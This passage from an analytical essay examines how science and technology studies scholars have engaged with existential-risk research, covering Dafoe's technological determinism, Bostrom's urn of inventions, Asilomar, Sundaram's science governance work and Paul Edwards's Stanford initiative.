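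Some critics of AI have become dissatisfied with this kind of criticism. *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* calls it "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what is going on. A scholar writing on the website of 4S, the STS society, noted that sociologists had studied expectations for over 20 years and asked whether they could add anything useful now. The society's previous joint conference with its European counterpart had included four panel sessions on hype.

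### Looking ahead without a probability

STS scholars criticise forecasts, but they have also done a good deal of forward-looking work, much of it in response to a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and users depend on it and changing it is expensive. Forecasters try to escape the dilemma by learning about the harm earlier, whereas STS scholars have mostly tried to keep the technology easier to change.

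Constructive technology assessment, which Arie Rip and other Dutch scholars developed from the 1980s, is one way of doing this. Earlier assessors mainly tried to tell governments what effects a technology would have. In the constructive version, organisers bring developers together with users, regulators and critics while the design can still change. They may use scenarios to start the discussion, and a scenario that never comes true may still have been useful if it led the developers to alter the design.

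David Guston and colleagues at Arizona State University developed anticipatory governance in the 2000s, largely for nanotechnology. They combined foresight with public discussion and with social scientists working alongside researchers in laboratories. *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* describes foresight as articulating possible futures, which can be done without knowing how likely they are. The aim is to make institutions better at responding to whatever happens. A probability instead helps a government with a limited budget choose which preparations to pay for.

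Richard Owen, Phil Macnaghten and Jack Stilgoe built responsible innovation around anticipation, reflection, inclusive deliberation and responsiveness, the last of which requires researchers to be willing to change course. A British research council tried this approach in 2011 with SPICE, a project on cooling the planet by putting particles into the stratosphere. The engineers wanted to test a hose that would hang from a balloon a kilometre up and spray only water. A panel was satisfied that the test was physically safe but wanted more work on public views and on where the research might lead. The council postponed the test, and the team cancelled it in 2012, partly because of a dispute over a patent application. People worried mostly that the test might be a first step towards altering the climate, which an estimate of the danger from the balloon would not have covered.

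Jasanoff's 2003 article on "technologies of humility" is the most direct challenge to probability estimates. She thought methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave officials too much confidence and left out whatever did not fit the methods' assumptions. She proposed asking how people have framed a problem, who is vulnerable, who gains and loses, and what societies can learn from experience. A reader using her approach would ask why Ord treats AI as one danger in his estimate, when a surveillance state and a machine that escapes control would harm different people and need different remedies.

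All four approaches work best when people can change what they are doing after a mistake. SPICE researchers could stop at the balloon test, and a society that learns from a chemical spill can prevent the next one. Bostrom singled out existential risks because nobody could learn from the first disaster. The approaches could still help with smaller failures and policy choices that come before a catastrophe, but they give little guidance on how much to spend on guarding against a danger that may arrive without useful warning.

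### Doubts about declining to judge

In 2004 Bruno Latour, one of the best-known scholars in STS, published the essay "Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?" He had read that Frank Luntz, a Republican strategist, was advising politicians to keep stressing the lack of scientific certainty about global warming. Latour had spent much of his career showing how uncertain facts are while scientists are still making them, because he wanted to stop people from treating claims as settled too early. Now he feared that others were using similar arguments to discredit good evidence about a real danger.

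Scholars trained to question every claim in the same way had no special means of telling useful doubt from harmful doubt. Latour wanted critics to spend less time debunking and to help build support for "matters of concern", his term for things that people had good reason to care about. He did not claim that STS had caused climate denial, and Luntz had little need of a sociologist to teach him about doubt.

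Sudall (2022), in *Constructive Critique*, attacks the field more harshly. Sudall has a master's degree in the subject from University College London and was working in Britain's environment department. He lists Latour among scholars who support climate-denying think-tanks, which is hard to reconcile with the 2004 essay. His examples of particular dangers are more useful. He thinks STS scholars who studied how officials tried to reassure the public about mobile-phone radiation gave too little weight to physical evidence that the risk was minimal. He also argues that health agencies confused people early in the Covid-19 pandemic by presenting the value of masks as uncertain, and that clear advice worked better.

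Sudall also quotes Jasanoff as saying that most STS scholars "don't feel that they have things to say" about neoliberalism, justice or equality. Yet she and 52 co-authors compared national responses to Covid-19 and offered governments lessons. He takes this as proof that the field cannot really stick to description. The comparison also suggests that STS scholars can give practical advice about a catastrophe when they choose to.

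When STS scholars decline to judge whether a danger is real, other people still have to. A minister deciding whether to restrict a technology needs some view of the danger, and will get it from whoever offers one. STS scholars who object that a few philosophers and engineers have too much influence over such estimates add to that influence by withholding their own. Withholding them does let scholars avoid false precision and stay independent enough to study everyone involved. A scholar who had endorsed Ord's estimate, for example, might find it harder to interview people who rejected it.

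But a scholar can judge a danger without putting a number on it. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that states would need longer to rebuild nuclear weapons than people assumed, and Vogel argued that biological weapons were harder to make than people assumed. Anyone estimating either risk could use these findings to adjust their estimate.

Collins tried something similar with AI. In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), he argued that no computer would become fluent in a human language and pass a demanding test of it without being fully embedded in human society. Someone who accepted this would have lowered the first part of the calculation behind Ord's estimate. Language models that learned mostly from text have since become far more fluent than one would expect from his argument, although people still disagree about how much they understand. Because Collins committed himself to a claim about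 what machines could do, readers could compare it with later machines.

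## How existential-risk researchers received qualitative social science

STS scholars may also have stayed away because existential-risk researchers seemed to have little use for their work. Critics of the field often call this dismissal, which is accurate for researchers who read a study and decided, perhaps rightly, that it was no help. But some researchers had never heard of the studies, and others took them seriously enough to publish detailed arguments against them. Some have also looked for social scientists of another kind.

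### Literature the field did not cite

In *Calamity Theory* (2021), a short book of three critiques, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods accuse existential-risk research of neglect. Both came to the subject from literary studies, but Woods says in a podcast interview, The Good Robot's *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, that STS is now one of the two fields he works in most directly. The book is therefore one of the few long responses to existential-risk research by someone who works at least partly in STS.

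Its first chapter, *Endgame Philosophy*, responds to a comparison Bostrom made in 2013. He had searched Scopus, a database of scholarly publications, and found 900 papers on dung beetles but fewer than 50 on "human extinction". He thought it striking that academics paid so little attention to the more important subject. Schuster and Woods repeated the search in March 2020 with some terms of their own, and also searched JSTOR, which mainly holds work in the humanities and social sciences.

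| Search term | Scopus | JSTOR |
|---|---|---|
| existential risk | just over 100 | just over 100 |
| human extinction | 100 | 66,809 |
| genocide | 7,166 | 43,926 |
| extinction | 138,280 | 134,089 |
| dung beetles | 2,103 | not reported |

In Bostrom's search, papers on dung beetles outnumbered papers on human extinction by more than 18 to one, and in a later search the ratio was 21 to one. Schuster and Woods argue that his search was too narrow, because thousands of scholars study how people destroy one another on a huge scale but call the subject genocide, nuclear war or pandemics. The two critics in turn accuse existential-risk researchers of a "stunning lack of attention" to research on genocide.

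One of Schuster and Woods's figures is probably wrong. The JSTOR count for "human extinction" is half the count for "extinction" alone, and the phrase cannot be that common. The search engine probably returned every document that contained both words, such as an article on early human hunters and the extinction of the mammoth. Schuster and Woods warn that psychologists use "extinction" in another sense, but they don't caution readers about this number.

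Even correct counts can only show that a literature exists and what its authors call it, not whether existential-risk researchers read it. Finding that out would require searching those researchers' reference lists for works on genocide and works in STS.

Schuster and Woods offer better evidence in their close reading of Bostrom. In 2013 he published a graph of world population since 1900 and remarked that two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust "scarcely register" on it. They object that the graph makes his definition of existential risk look like a finding. It shows that the population kept growing, which nobody disputes, but it doesn't explain why people commit mass murder or whether they could do it on a larger scale. They also say that Bostrom cites very few philosophers of any school. If so, he wasn't neglecting social scientists in particular.

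The critics go too far when they say there is no evidence that "really any scholar" in the movement had learned about Indigenous responses to genocide. The critics had mainly read a few philosophers, and Woods told The Good Robot that the book concentrates on the early work of a fast-changing field. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) mentions how European ships and weapons destroyed Indigenous societies in the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, but it uses this history to show what an invention can do, not to draw lessons from the survivors.

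Existential-risk researchers could have used the literature they missed. The Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, whom Schuster and Woods quote, points out that Indigenous peoples have already lived through much of what other people fear from climate change, including collapsing ecosystems, economic ruin and forced relocation. Anyone estimating whether a society could recover from a catastrophe needs cases like these. Historians of genocide also know how governments recruit killers and silence opponents, which bears on how likely a lasting global tyranny is.

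Schuster and Woods argue that genocide already meets Bostrom's definition of an existential risk, because its perpetrators try to permanently change what kinds of human beings exist. Perpetrators may well intend that, but the definition depends on what happens to humanity as a whole, and most of humanity survived every past genocide. Their argument is stronger as a case for changing the definition than as an interpretation of it.

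In the interview, Woods adds that feminist work on embodiment is "basically completely absent" from writing on existential risk. Scholars such as N. Katherine Hayles argue that intelligence cannot be separated from having a body and living among other bodies. Bostrom assumes the opposite in his largest estimates of the future population, which include minds that run on computers. The fluency of language models is evidence against the strongest version of Hayles's view, as it is against Collins's. But it doesn't establish that a simulated person would have a life worth counting, so longtermists still need to answer her.

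### A discussion of the Heidelberg centre

People can also look at qualitative work and decide that it does not help them, as happened in a short Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the Käte Hamburger Centre for Apocalyptic and Post-Apocalyptic Studies. The centre opened in Heidelberg in 2021 with €9 million from the German government for its first four years. Its scholars mostly study how people imagine the end of the world, in novels and conspiracy theories as well as in scientific forecasts.

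Somebody who had just come across the centre recommended it to the forum. Effective altruists often heard that they ignored other disciplines, and the centre had engaged with their ideas. The post linked to a recorded talk on longtermism. One reader thought the speaker had treated research on global risks as a symptom to diagnose instead of discussing the risks. Another called the talk a disaster, complaining that the speaker attributed views to the philosopher William MacAskill that he would not recognise, and had suggested that well-known people worked on AI to prove men superior to women.

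The first reader had also compared the two groups to scientists and philosophers of science. Someone else replied that the Heidelberg scholars were mainly critics and therefore more like sociologists of science or STS scholars, and the first reader agreed. Both understood STS as criticism, and neither mentioned that sociologists had studied how hard it is to build a bomb or grow a virus.

A harsher commenter doubted that critical sociologists had ever helped anyone see the world more accurately, and challenged the others to bet on it. Some sociologists could accept such a bet. If tacit knowledge matters as much as Vogel believes, most novices with good instructions should fail at laboratory work, and a trial by Hong and colleagues could have disproved this. But it is hard to bet on the claim that researchers fear AI because of their feelings about men and women. The commenter's objection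 was reasonable for claims like this one, but the commenter applied it to both kinds of sociology.

These few people were writing quickly and do not represent the whole field. The person who started the discussion soon admitted they had not studied the centre's work. Contact with the centre also continued. One of its directors had attended a Cambridge conference on catastrophic risk in 2022, and the reader who disliked the recorded talk planned to hear another of its scholars speak in Cambridge that week.

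The tone of a criticism may matter less than whether the critic shares the field's aim. Cremer and Kemp wrote that existing approaches to existential risk were "not yet fit for purpose" and might even increase the harm, a criticism at least as severe as anything the commenters reported from Heidelberg. But they also called the study of global catastrophes vital, and listed problems that people trying to reduce the risks could work on, such as how to assess risk and deal with uncertainty.

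### The social science the field asked for

Existential-risk researchers did ask social scientists for help, often psychologists. The Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019) called for research on how likely people think humanity is to survive and how much they value different possible futures, such as those with larger or happier populations. It also asked whether people reason differently about the distant future because it feels remote. The paper predicted that the psychology of longtermism would grow in the coming years and expressed hope that it would reveal biases to correct.

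Effective Thesis's *Attitudes towards Existential Risk* makes a similar appeal to students choosing a research topic. It describes human psychology as a neglected bottleneck in every effort to deal with existential risk. The page is mainly for psychology students, but it is also meant to offer research questions to people in other disciplines.

Psychology fits easily into what existential-risk researchers already do. If a survey found that most people think extinction is only slightly worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone, a longtermist could treat this as an obstacle and test different ways of explaining what would be lost. The experiment would produce a number without requiring the longtermist to reconsider anything.

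An STS scholar would find the word "bias" premature, because it assumes that somebody already knows the right answer. Under Bloor's rules, a scholar who explained why the public gives little weight to future generations would also have to explain why longtermists give them so much. That would make existential-risk researchers the subjects of the study. Few people commission such research on themselves, although the Cambridge centre came close with its project on the culture of science.

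Some existential-risk researchers wanted social scientists to study the public's judgement, and showed less interest in those who would study the researchers' own. This suggests that "existential-risk researchers ignored social science" is too broad. But the evidence is two short pages appealing for psychologists, which do not amount to a rejection of sociologists and cannot show how the field as a whole chose its collaborators.

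### Dafoe's defence of technological determinism

The most careful disagreement with STS came from Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale who later led AI governance research at the Future of Humanity Institute. In 2015 he published an article on technological determinism in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, a leading STS journal. Dafoe argued that most STS scholars had gone too far in rejecting determinism.

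Dafoe observed that hardly anybody claims to be a technological determinist. Critics apply the label to other people's arguments, and then often feel no need to test them. He proposed a more useful definition, under which a claim is more determinist the more it emphasizes technology's tendency to develop in ways that nobody chose (its autonomy) and its tendency to shape society. Scholars can then ask how much determinism is true in a given case.

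Either tendency can occur without the other. A government may freely choose to build a dam that changes how everyone in the valley lives, so the dam shapes society without having developed by itself. Conversely, several engineers may make the same small improvement to a pump in the same year, and that improvement may change almost nothing even though it would have been hard to prevent.

Dafoe also separated claims that critics tend to lump together as technological determinism. Some of these claims are respectable. The historian Thomas Hughes found that large systems such as electricity grids gain "momentum" as they age. People can shape a young system fairly easily, but an old one has so much equipment, money and staff attached that it mostly shapes them. Langdon Winner, a political theorist widely read in STS, argued that some machines require a certain kind of politics. A state with atomic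 bombs, for example, needs a strict chain of command to control them. The most extreme claim is that history must pass through a fixed series of inventions whatever anyone does. Evidence against this claim does not refute Hughes or Winner.

He then asked under what conditions each side is right, and he stressed the scale of analysis most. Accounts at different scales can both be correct. Pinch and Bijker's study of the early bicycle, for example, is small in scale. Sporting young men liked the high-wheeled machine because it was fast and dangerous, while other riders wanted something they would not fall off, and for years it was unclear which design would win. A historian comparing whole countries over a century would see that nearly all of them ended up with bicycles, railways and rifles.

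Dafoe then proposed a mechanism, which he called military–economic adaptationism, to explain why choices that look free up close add up to a predictable path. Individuals may choose freely, but competition among states and firms determines which choices last. Some technologies make states and firms richer or stronger, and a state that refuses such a technology falls behind, then either copies its rivals or loses to them.

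Simple arithmetic shows how this could work. Imagine ten equally powerful states, and suppose that one adopts a technology that makes its power grow 3 per cent a year faster than everyone else's. The other nine refuse it. After five years, the adopter's share of total power has risen from 10 per cent to only 11.4 per cent, and a sociologist visiting the nine would report that they had made a free choice without much cost. After a century, the adopter is 19 times as powerful as each of the others and holds 68 per cent of the total:

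1.03¹⁰⁰ / (1.03¹⁰⁰ + 9) ≈ 0.68

The result depends heavily on the size of the advantage. If the technology added only 0.3 per cent a year, the adopter would hold 13 per cent after a century and the other nine could keep refusing it. An enforceable agreement among all ten not to adopt the technology would also stop the process. Dafoe's mechanism therefore depends on how strong competition is and how well states can cooperate, both of which researchers can study.

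Dafoe fitted the mechanism into a broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism, in which people keep producing new combinations of technologies and institutions and various forces select among them. The tastes of different groups of riders selected among bicycle designs, a process STS scholars explain best, while war played a larger part in selecting battleships. Dafoe therefore treated the STS view and his own mechanism as special cases of his theory. An STS scholar could fairly reply that a theory allowing for every outcome explains little until it predicts which kind of selection will prevail.

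STS scholars noticed the article, though not always for its main argument. Dotson (2015), writing in another STS journal, cites it among works on how people come to believe that a technology is obligatory or unavoidable. Dotson worries that such beliefs are antidemocratic, since citizens who think they have no choice will not ask for one. This is a serious objection to determinism as a political slogan, but it doesn't show that the belief is false, because Dafoe's ten states would diverge in the same way whatever their citizens had read about determinism.

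But beliefs can also create the competition. A government that expects its rivals to build a weapon may start building first, and then the rivals have to respond. The resulting race would look like Dafoe's mechanism at work, even though it began with a guess about the rivals' intentions.

### Japan and China

Nineteenth-century Japan and China are a natural test of the mechanism. Western powers threatened both countries with better weapons and ships. Japan began to remake its government and industry after the Meiji Restoration of 1868, while China took about three decades longer to make comparable changes and lost a war to Japan in the meantime.

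Much of this fits Dafoe's account. Yamamura (1977) argued that Japan's military aims and its wars against China and Russia contributed significantly to its technological development. Government arsenals and shipyards adopted foreign techniques and spread them to other Japanese firms. Economic historians had tended to see the military spending as a drain on growth. Yamamura's account suggests that the threat of war changed what Japanese engineers learned to make well beyond weapons.

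China's delay is harder to explain by competition, because China faced the threat too. In *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, Haym and Motin (2025) start from the theory that states respond to a threat by strengthening themselves, and ask why one of the two countries modernised its state and the other failed. They attribute the difference partly to what each country's elites believed.

A thirty-year delay hardly matters to somebody comparing civilisations, but it matters a great deal to somebody worried about a particular technology, since existential-risk research is less than thirty years old. Even if competition eventually forces every state to adopt a dangerous technology, a delay that long might leave enough time to make it safer.

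Readers may also find determinism in military history because historians put it there. A history that lists the weapons that won wars, for example, will make those weapons look inevitable. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) observes that STS scholars and historians of technology have argued about the concept for half a century, while military historians have mostly avoided it and can slip into determinist explanations without meaning to.

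### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial and grey ones do some harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom thinks is mostly luck. If research continues and the urn contains a black ball, someone will eventually draw it.

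Bostrom's examples show how different the black balls could be. New tools might let anyone with basic training in biology kill millions. A weapon might give whoever strikes first such an advantage that rivals dare not wait. Or companies might profit from a process whose harm is spread so widely that nobody can regulate it. He says that civilisation would probably not survive such a discovery in its "semi-anarchic default condition", meaning a world with limited policing, weak global government and people who want many different things.

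The word "eventually" depends on a probability calculation. Suppose that one invention in 1,000 is black. The chance of drawing *n* inventions without a black one is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to about 50 per cent after 693 inventions and to 0.7 per cent after 5,000. Any fixed probability above zero makes a black invention almost certain if people keep drawing long enough. Engler and Fischer (2024), in *Drawing blanks and winning*, used the urn to quantify the catastrophic risk from human ingenuity.

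STS scholars would object to the urn metaphor before they objected to the numbers. The balls in an urn already exist, with fixed colours, and it makes no difference who draws them, whereas people shape technologies by deciding what to fund, which version to build and who may use it. The same discovery can be harmless in one sociotechnical system and disastrous in another. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram 2023) makes a similar point, that science and technology do not exist apart from society. MacKenzie and Spinardi's work on nuclear weapons even suggests that people could uninvent some technologies, which Bostrom thinks is impossible.

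If this objection is right, the risk need not stay the same from one invention to the next. Suppose each of the first thousand inventions carried a risk of one in 1,000, each of the next thousand half that risk, and so on. The chance of never drawing a black ball would then settle at about 13.5 per cent, however long people went on inventing. That is still alarming, but with a constant risk the chance would fall towards zero, and if the risk fell faster the chance would be higher. The remaining dispute is over whether funding rules, laboratory customs and ordinary law can reduce the risk quickly enough. Bostrom could accept everything that STS scholars say about how people make technologies and still doubt that such measures are enough, since he thinks some dangers would require far stronger policing and global government.

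Dafoe's mechanism, published four years before Bostrom's article, offers an answer to the STS objection because it does not require the balls in Bostrom's urn to exist in advance. Even if people invent and choose as freely as STS scholars describe, a dangerous technology will spread if it gives states or firms an advantage that their rivals cannot safely ignore, since one country's refusal only lets another go first.

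The answer covers some of Bostrom's black balls better than others. Competition explains why a state would acquire the first-strike weapon and why a firm would adopt the profitable process, but not why a government would want its citizens to be able to make a plague at home. That danger would have to be a by-product of something useful, such as cheaper tools for making medicines, and a regulator might then be able to restrict the dangerous use while keeping the rest. STS scholars who study how laboratories work would be well placed to judge whether that could succeed.

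### Evidence that could decide between them

The spread of nuclear weapons is an obvious test case. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and today there are nine. Many countries that could have built the bomb decided against it, which seems to support the STS view. But several of them were protected by an ally's bombs, so Dafoe could say that they had only borrowed the military advantage, not given it up. States that could have built the bomb and had serious enemies but no nuclear ally would be a better test of the two explanations. If many such states refused the bomb and remained secure, competition is weaker than Dafoe's theory requires.

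Researchers could also compare periods of strong and weak rivalry. If Dafoe is right, states under threat should adopt similar technologies quickly, and states that feel safe should differ more. On an STS account that stresses local culture and institutions, large differences should persist even under threat, as they did for a generation between Japan and China.

A biased choice of cases could distort either test. Historians know most about technologies that spread, so a sample from history books will make it seem that useful inventions are always adopted. Researchers would need to list what was technically possible at the time, including projects that governments cancelled and weapons that armies turned down. The British balloon experiment would belong on that list, although it is weak evidence about rivalry because no competitor was trying to do it first.

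The two sides would also have to agree on the scale before seeing the results. Otherwise Dafoe's supporters could explain away any refusal as a local delay, and STS scholars any convergence by pointing to differences in design. For existential risk, the useful scale is probably a few decades and a few powerful states. That is a longer period than most laboratory studies cover, but much shorter than the history of civilisation. Both sides have rarely tested their theories at that scale.

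## Scholars who worked across the divide

A few scholars worked in both fields, and they offer a rough test of the explanations given so far. If a factor kept most STS scholars out of existential-risk research, those who entered it should mostly be people that factor did not affect.

| Suspected cause | Where the crossings should be |
|---|---|
| Objections to effective-altruist money | In posts that universities or governments pay for |
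| Objections to longtermism | Where people study extinction without relying on the value of the far future |
| Reluctance to forecast | In research on governance and practice, with no probabilities |
| Career risk | Among people with tenure |

Only people who have trained or taught in STS count here as scholars who worked across the divide. Many existential-risk researchers borrow ideas from STS without having done either, and their work shows only that the ideas reached their field.

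### Steering science at Cambridge

Lalitha Sundaram, who studies biological risk at the Cambridge centre, borrows from science and technology studies. Her 2023 chapter on science governance cites Jasanoff, Arie Rip and the scholars who developed responsible innovation. But her doctorate was in molecular biology, on how a parasite changes the cells it infects. She then moved towards governance through a project to bring a biological arsenic sensor into use, where she worked on regulation and responsible innovation.

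Sundaram objects to the idea that societies must either leave scientists alone or control them from above. Under the first option, a market might still discourage risky work, for example through insurance premiums, but no insurer could pay out after human extinction. People who worry about human survival have long been drawn to the second. Bertrand Russell wanted a world government with a monopoly of military force, and Sundaram sees a similar idea in Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", although she acknowledges that Bostrom does not claim such a system would be desirable overall.

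She prefers to treat governance as steering rather than gatekeeping. A gatekeeper decides whether a finished proposal may go ahead. Steering includes everything that shapes the proposal, such as the scientists' training, their funders' wishes, their colleagues' opinions and the law. For example, a safety committee can only approve or reject a virologist's experiment on why a strain spreads so well. Long before that review, a supervisor could have taught the virologist to ask whether a weakened strain would answer the same question, and a funder could have offered to pay for the safer version.

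Scientists who want to show that they can govern themselves often point to the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford had joined DNA molecules in new combinations, and Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had shown that bacteria would copy such DNA. After discussing the work at a 1973 meeting, scientists asked the American national academies to study the hazards. Berg and others then called on researchers to postpone some experiments until a conference could consider them. Nobody had been harmed, and as far as anyone can tell, researchers kept to the pause.

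The three-day conference produced broad guidelines. The riskier an experiment seemed, the stronger the containment it would need. Researchers were also to develop safer host organisms and put off certain experiments, including some with DNA from pathogens. The guidelines became the basis for regulation in the United States and much of the world.

Sundaram doubts that Asilomar deserves its reputation as a model. About 150 molecular biologists attended, along with a handful of non-practising lawyers, one bioethicist and a few journalists under an effective embargo. The agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy. She quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who wrote that the issue had become "a technical problem to be solved by technical means", and that the purposes of the research and its possible abuses were excluded. She also asks whether the scientists were making a show of caution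 to avoid stricter rules from outside.

The most serious omission for existential risk was warfare. In the 1970s the Soviet Union was building a secret programme to make weapons with the new genetics, and containment guidelines could not have stopped it. A more varied group of participants might have put warfare on the agenda, but a conference of scientists would still have had little power over a state prepared to break a treaty it had signed.

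Sundaram interviewed people who do biology in community laboratories, outside universities. Some existential-risk researchers fear that a lone amateur could make a pathogen this way. She found codes of ethics and practice, screening of would-be members and, in some laboratories, a rule that people work in pairs. Several laboratory leaders also helped write a biosafety handbook in 2020. Members help run the laboratories and worry about their reputation, so they have good reason to be careful.

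These interviews make it less plausible that the movement is lawless, but they are weaker evidence about attackers. Somebody planning an attack would avoid a laboratory that screens its members, and would probably avoid a visiting researcher too. Members who want to look responsible may also describe their habits favourably. If good customs led 999 out of every 1,000 users of a technique to behave well, 100 out of 100,000 users would still behave badly. Steering could prevent many ordinary accidents and still leave a danger that calls for a gatekeeper, such as a company that checks orders for dangerous DNA.

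Most of Sundaram's proposals concern training and institutions. She wants science students to take compulsory modules on existential risk, universities to support doctoral students whose supervisors don't care about such questions, and a wider range of scientists to attend expert meetings under the Biological Weapons Convention. She also wants professional societies to be open about money from the arms and fossil-fuel industries, and universities about similar partnerships. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, for instance, gives over £8.5 million to more than 50 universities. She does not raise the same concern about effective-altruist donors, and she suggests the movement's student groups as one way to reach young scientists.

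### From odds to pathways

Sundaram and Mani (2025) reviewed the field in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, written for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council. Lara Mani, also at the Cambridge centre, specialises in geological hazards and how to communicate them, so she is not an STS scholar either. The review follows Beard and Torres in dividing the field's history into three waves. The first wave was made up of alarmed scientists, including physicists who worried about the atomic bomb, and the second of Bostrom and other philosophers. The third includes researchers from many disciplines, who tend to study how failures spread through connected systems.

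The review defines existential risk as the possibility of extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. The definition leaves out loss of potential, which Bostrom's includes, so people who reject longtermism can use it.

Sundaram and Mani think Ord's estimates neglect how a disaster would unfold. A pandemic, for example, could kill everybody only if the pathogen had particular characteristics and particular institutions failed. They also repeat Mani's earlier complaint, made with Michael Cassidy, that Ord badly underestimated the danger from volcanoes. Ord's figure for this century was one in 10,000, while Cassidy and Mani put the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption as high as one in six.

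The two figures measure different things, however. Ord was estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe, and an eruption can threaten civilisation without permanently destroying it. Both figures could be right if about one such eruption in 1,700 led to an existential catastrophe:

(1/10,000) ÷ (1/6) ≈ 1/1,700

The disagreement is then about what happens after the eruption, which depends on food stocks, shipping and governments as well as geology. STS scholars could study that without estimating an overall probability.

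In 2025 Constantin Arnscheidt and colleagues at the Cambridge centre proposed a framework that distinguishes four systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk. Hazards, such as an eruption, interact with vulnerabilities, such as a country's reliance on imported food. Amplification spreads the damage, as when other countries respond to a shortage by banning exports. Latent risk arises from what people do now but becomes active only if the world changes.

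At a Stanford conference in 2023, Florian Jehn, the bibliometric review's lead author, described a case that could serve as an example of latent risk. Governments have good reason to reduce the nitrogen that escapes from overused fertiliser. But after a nuclear war, when survivors might have no artificial fertiliser, the surplus nitrogen could help them grow food. *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, an account of the conference from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), calls this a paradox.

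Arnscheidt and colleagues took their approach from research on complex adaptive systems. Without much help from STS, they developed an idea close to its concept of a sociotechnical system. An STS scholar would also ask about things that a map of connections cannot show, such as who decided that a country should rely on imported food and who would go hungry first.

### Paul Edwards at Stanford

Paul Edwards is an STS scholar, although his doctorate is in History of Consciousness. According to CISAC's *Paul N. Edwards*, he taught in Stanford's STS programme from 1992, founded another STS programme at the University of Michigan and returned to Stanford in 2017. He now directs the Stanford programme. His book *The Closed World* describes how computers, military strategy and the cognitive sciences shaped one another during the Cold War, and *A Vast Machine* is a history of the data and models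 behind climate science.

Edwards came to existential-risk research through an email. Soon after Stanford hired him, Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist he had never met, wrote to ask whether he wanted to teach a course on preventing human extinction. In The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020), Edwards recalls immediately saying yes. He had worked on climate change for 30 years, and before that mainly on computers in nuclear war, so the subject was not entirely new to him. They first taught the course in spring 2019, covering climate change, nuclear war, plague and uncontrollable AI. It had about 100 students in its second year.

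In May 2020 Luby and Edwards launched the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, an alliance of the STS programme, CISAC, Stanford Global Health and local effective altruists. The president of the student effective-altruism group helped design a summer programme that paid undergraduates $7,500 each for research projects. The initiative also planned to link its activities to a new concentration in catastrophic risks within the STS major. MATS, the programme for new AI alignment researchers, began as one of the initiative's projects.

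Effective-altruist donors supported the work from early on. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University* records a grant of $250,000 in December 2019 to expand activities around the course. Open Philanthropy then recommended $1.5 million over two years for uses including student fellowships, research, speakers and faculty support. A later gift of $630,000, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative General Support*, brings the total to $2.38 million. The source of the money evidently did not deter Edwards. The grants cannot have drawn him in either, because he had agreed to teach the course before Open Philanthropy made the first one.

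His own research for the initiative is about governance. In *Is Climate Change Ungovernable?*, Edwards (2023) argues that governments can always reverse a climate policy and that major reversals have already happened. If the climate is as sensitive to greenhouse gases as the higher estimates suggest, the pledges under the Paris Agreement would be too weak even if governments kept them all. He concludes that present institutions have a high chance of failing to prevent catastrophic climate change.

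Reversals matter because a policy has to last. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a large country has a one in 20 chance each year of abandoning its climate policy. The chance that it will do so at least once in 30 years is:

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

In a talk of the same name in Johannesburg, Edwards suggested how people might make reversal harder. Fossil-fuel infrastructure commits a country to emissions far into the future, and zero-emission infrastructure could commit it to a different path. In the example, a country that had replaced its coal plants would have a much lower yearly chance of going back. Edwards also hoped for new "sociotechnical imaginaries", an STS term for shared visions of a future that science and technology could help bring about.

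Edwards was therefore willing to make a gloomy forecast. He also had some practice at forecasting. According to Stanford University's *Paul Edwards*, he was one of 234 lead authors on the physical-science volume of the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. That volume uses words such as "likely" for fixed ranges of probability ("likely" means at least 66 per cent). In his paper on governance, he summed up the prospects in words, without giving a percentage.

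The STS programme also co-sponsored the initiative's 2023 conference. The agenda included the ethics of "radical longtermism", according to FSI's *Stanford Existential Risks Conference*. Émile Torres, co-author of the TESCREAL critique, spoke there about people who have wanted to kill vast numbers of others. *Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades*, edited by Zimmer, Undheim and Edwards (2023), collects papers from history, sociology, aesthetics and other disciplines. It includes Yang and Sandberg's *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (2023), which discusses prediction markets and forecasting tournaments as ways to anticipate disasters. Anders Sandberg worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Edwards and his co-editors thus published forecasters alongside people who wanted to change the field.

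Dan Zimmer, one of those editors, told CISAC that the field needed more kinds of people. He said that attempts to save humankind in the twentieth century turned into justifications for excluding, dispossessing or exterminating some of it, and that a small group of similar specialists can easily mistake the end of its own way of life for the end of the world. Zimmer also studies how existential-risk research took shape in the early 2000s, according to Futurized's *Dan Zimmer*. He did this work, which is close to what an STS scholar might have done, inside an existential-risk institute.

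The initiative's link with STS may depend heavily on Edwards. CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* lists neither Edwards nor any session on STS. Its speakers covered AI, weapons, energy and biodefence. This is weak evidence, however, because the programme covers a single day, the organisers had chosen emerging technologies as the theme, and Edwards works mainly on climate.

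### Biosecurity

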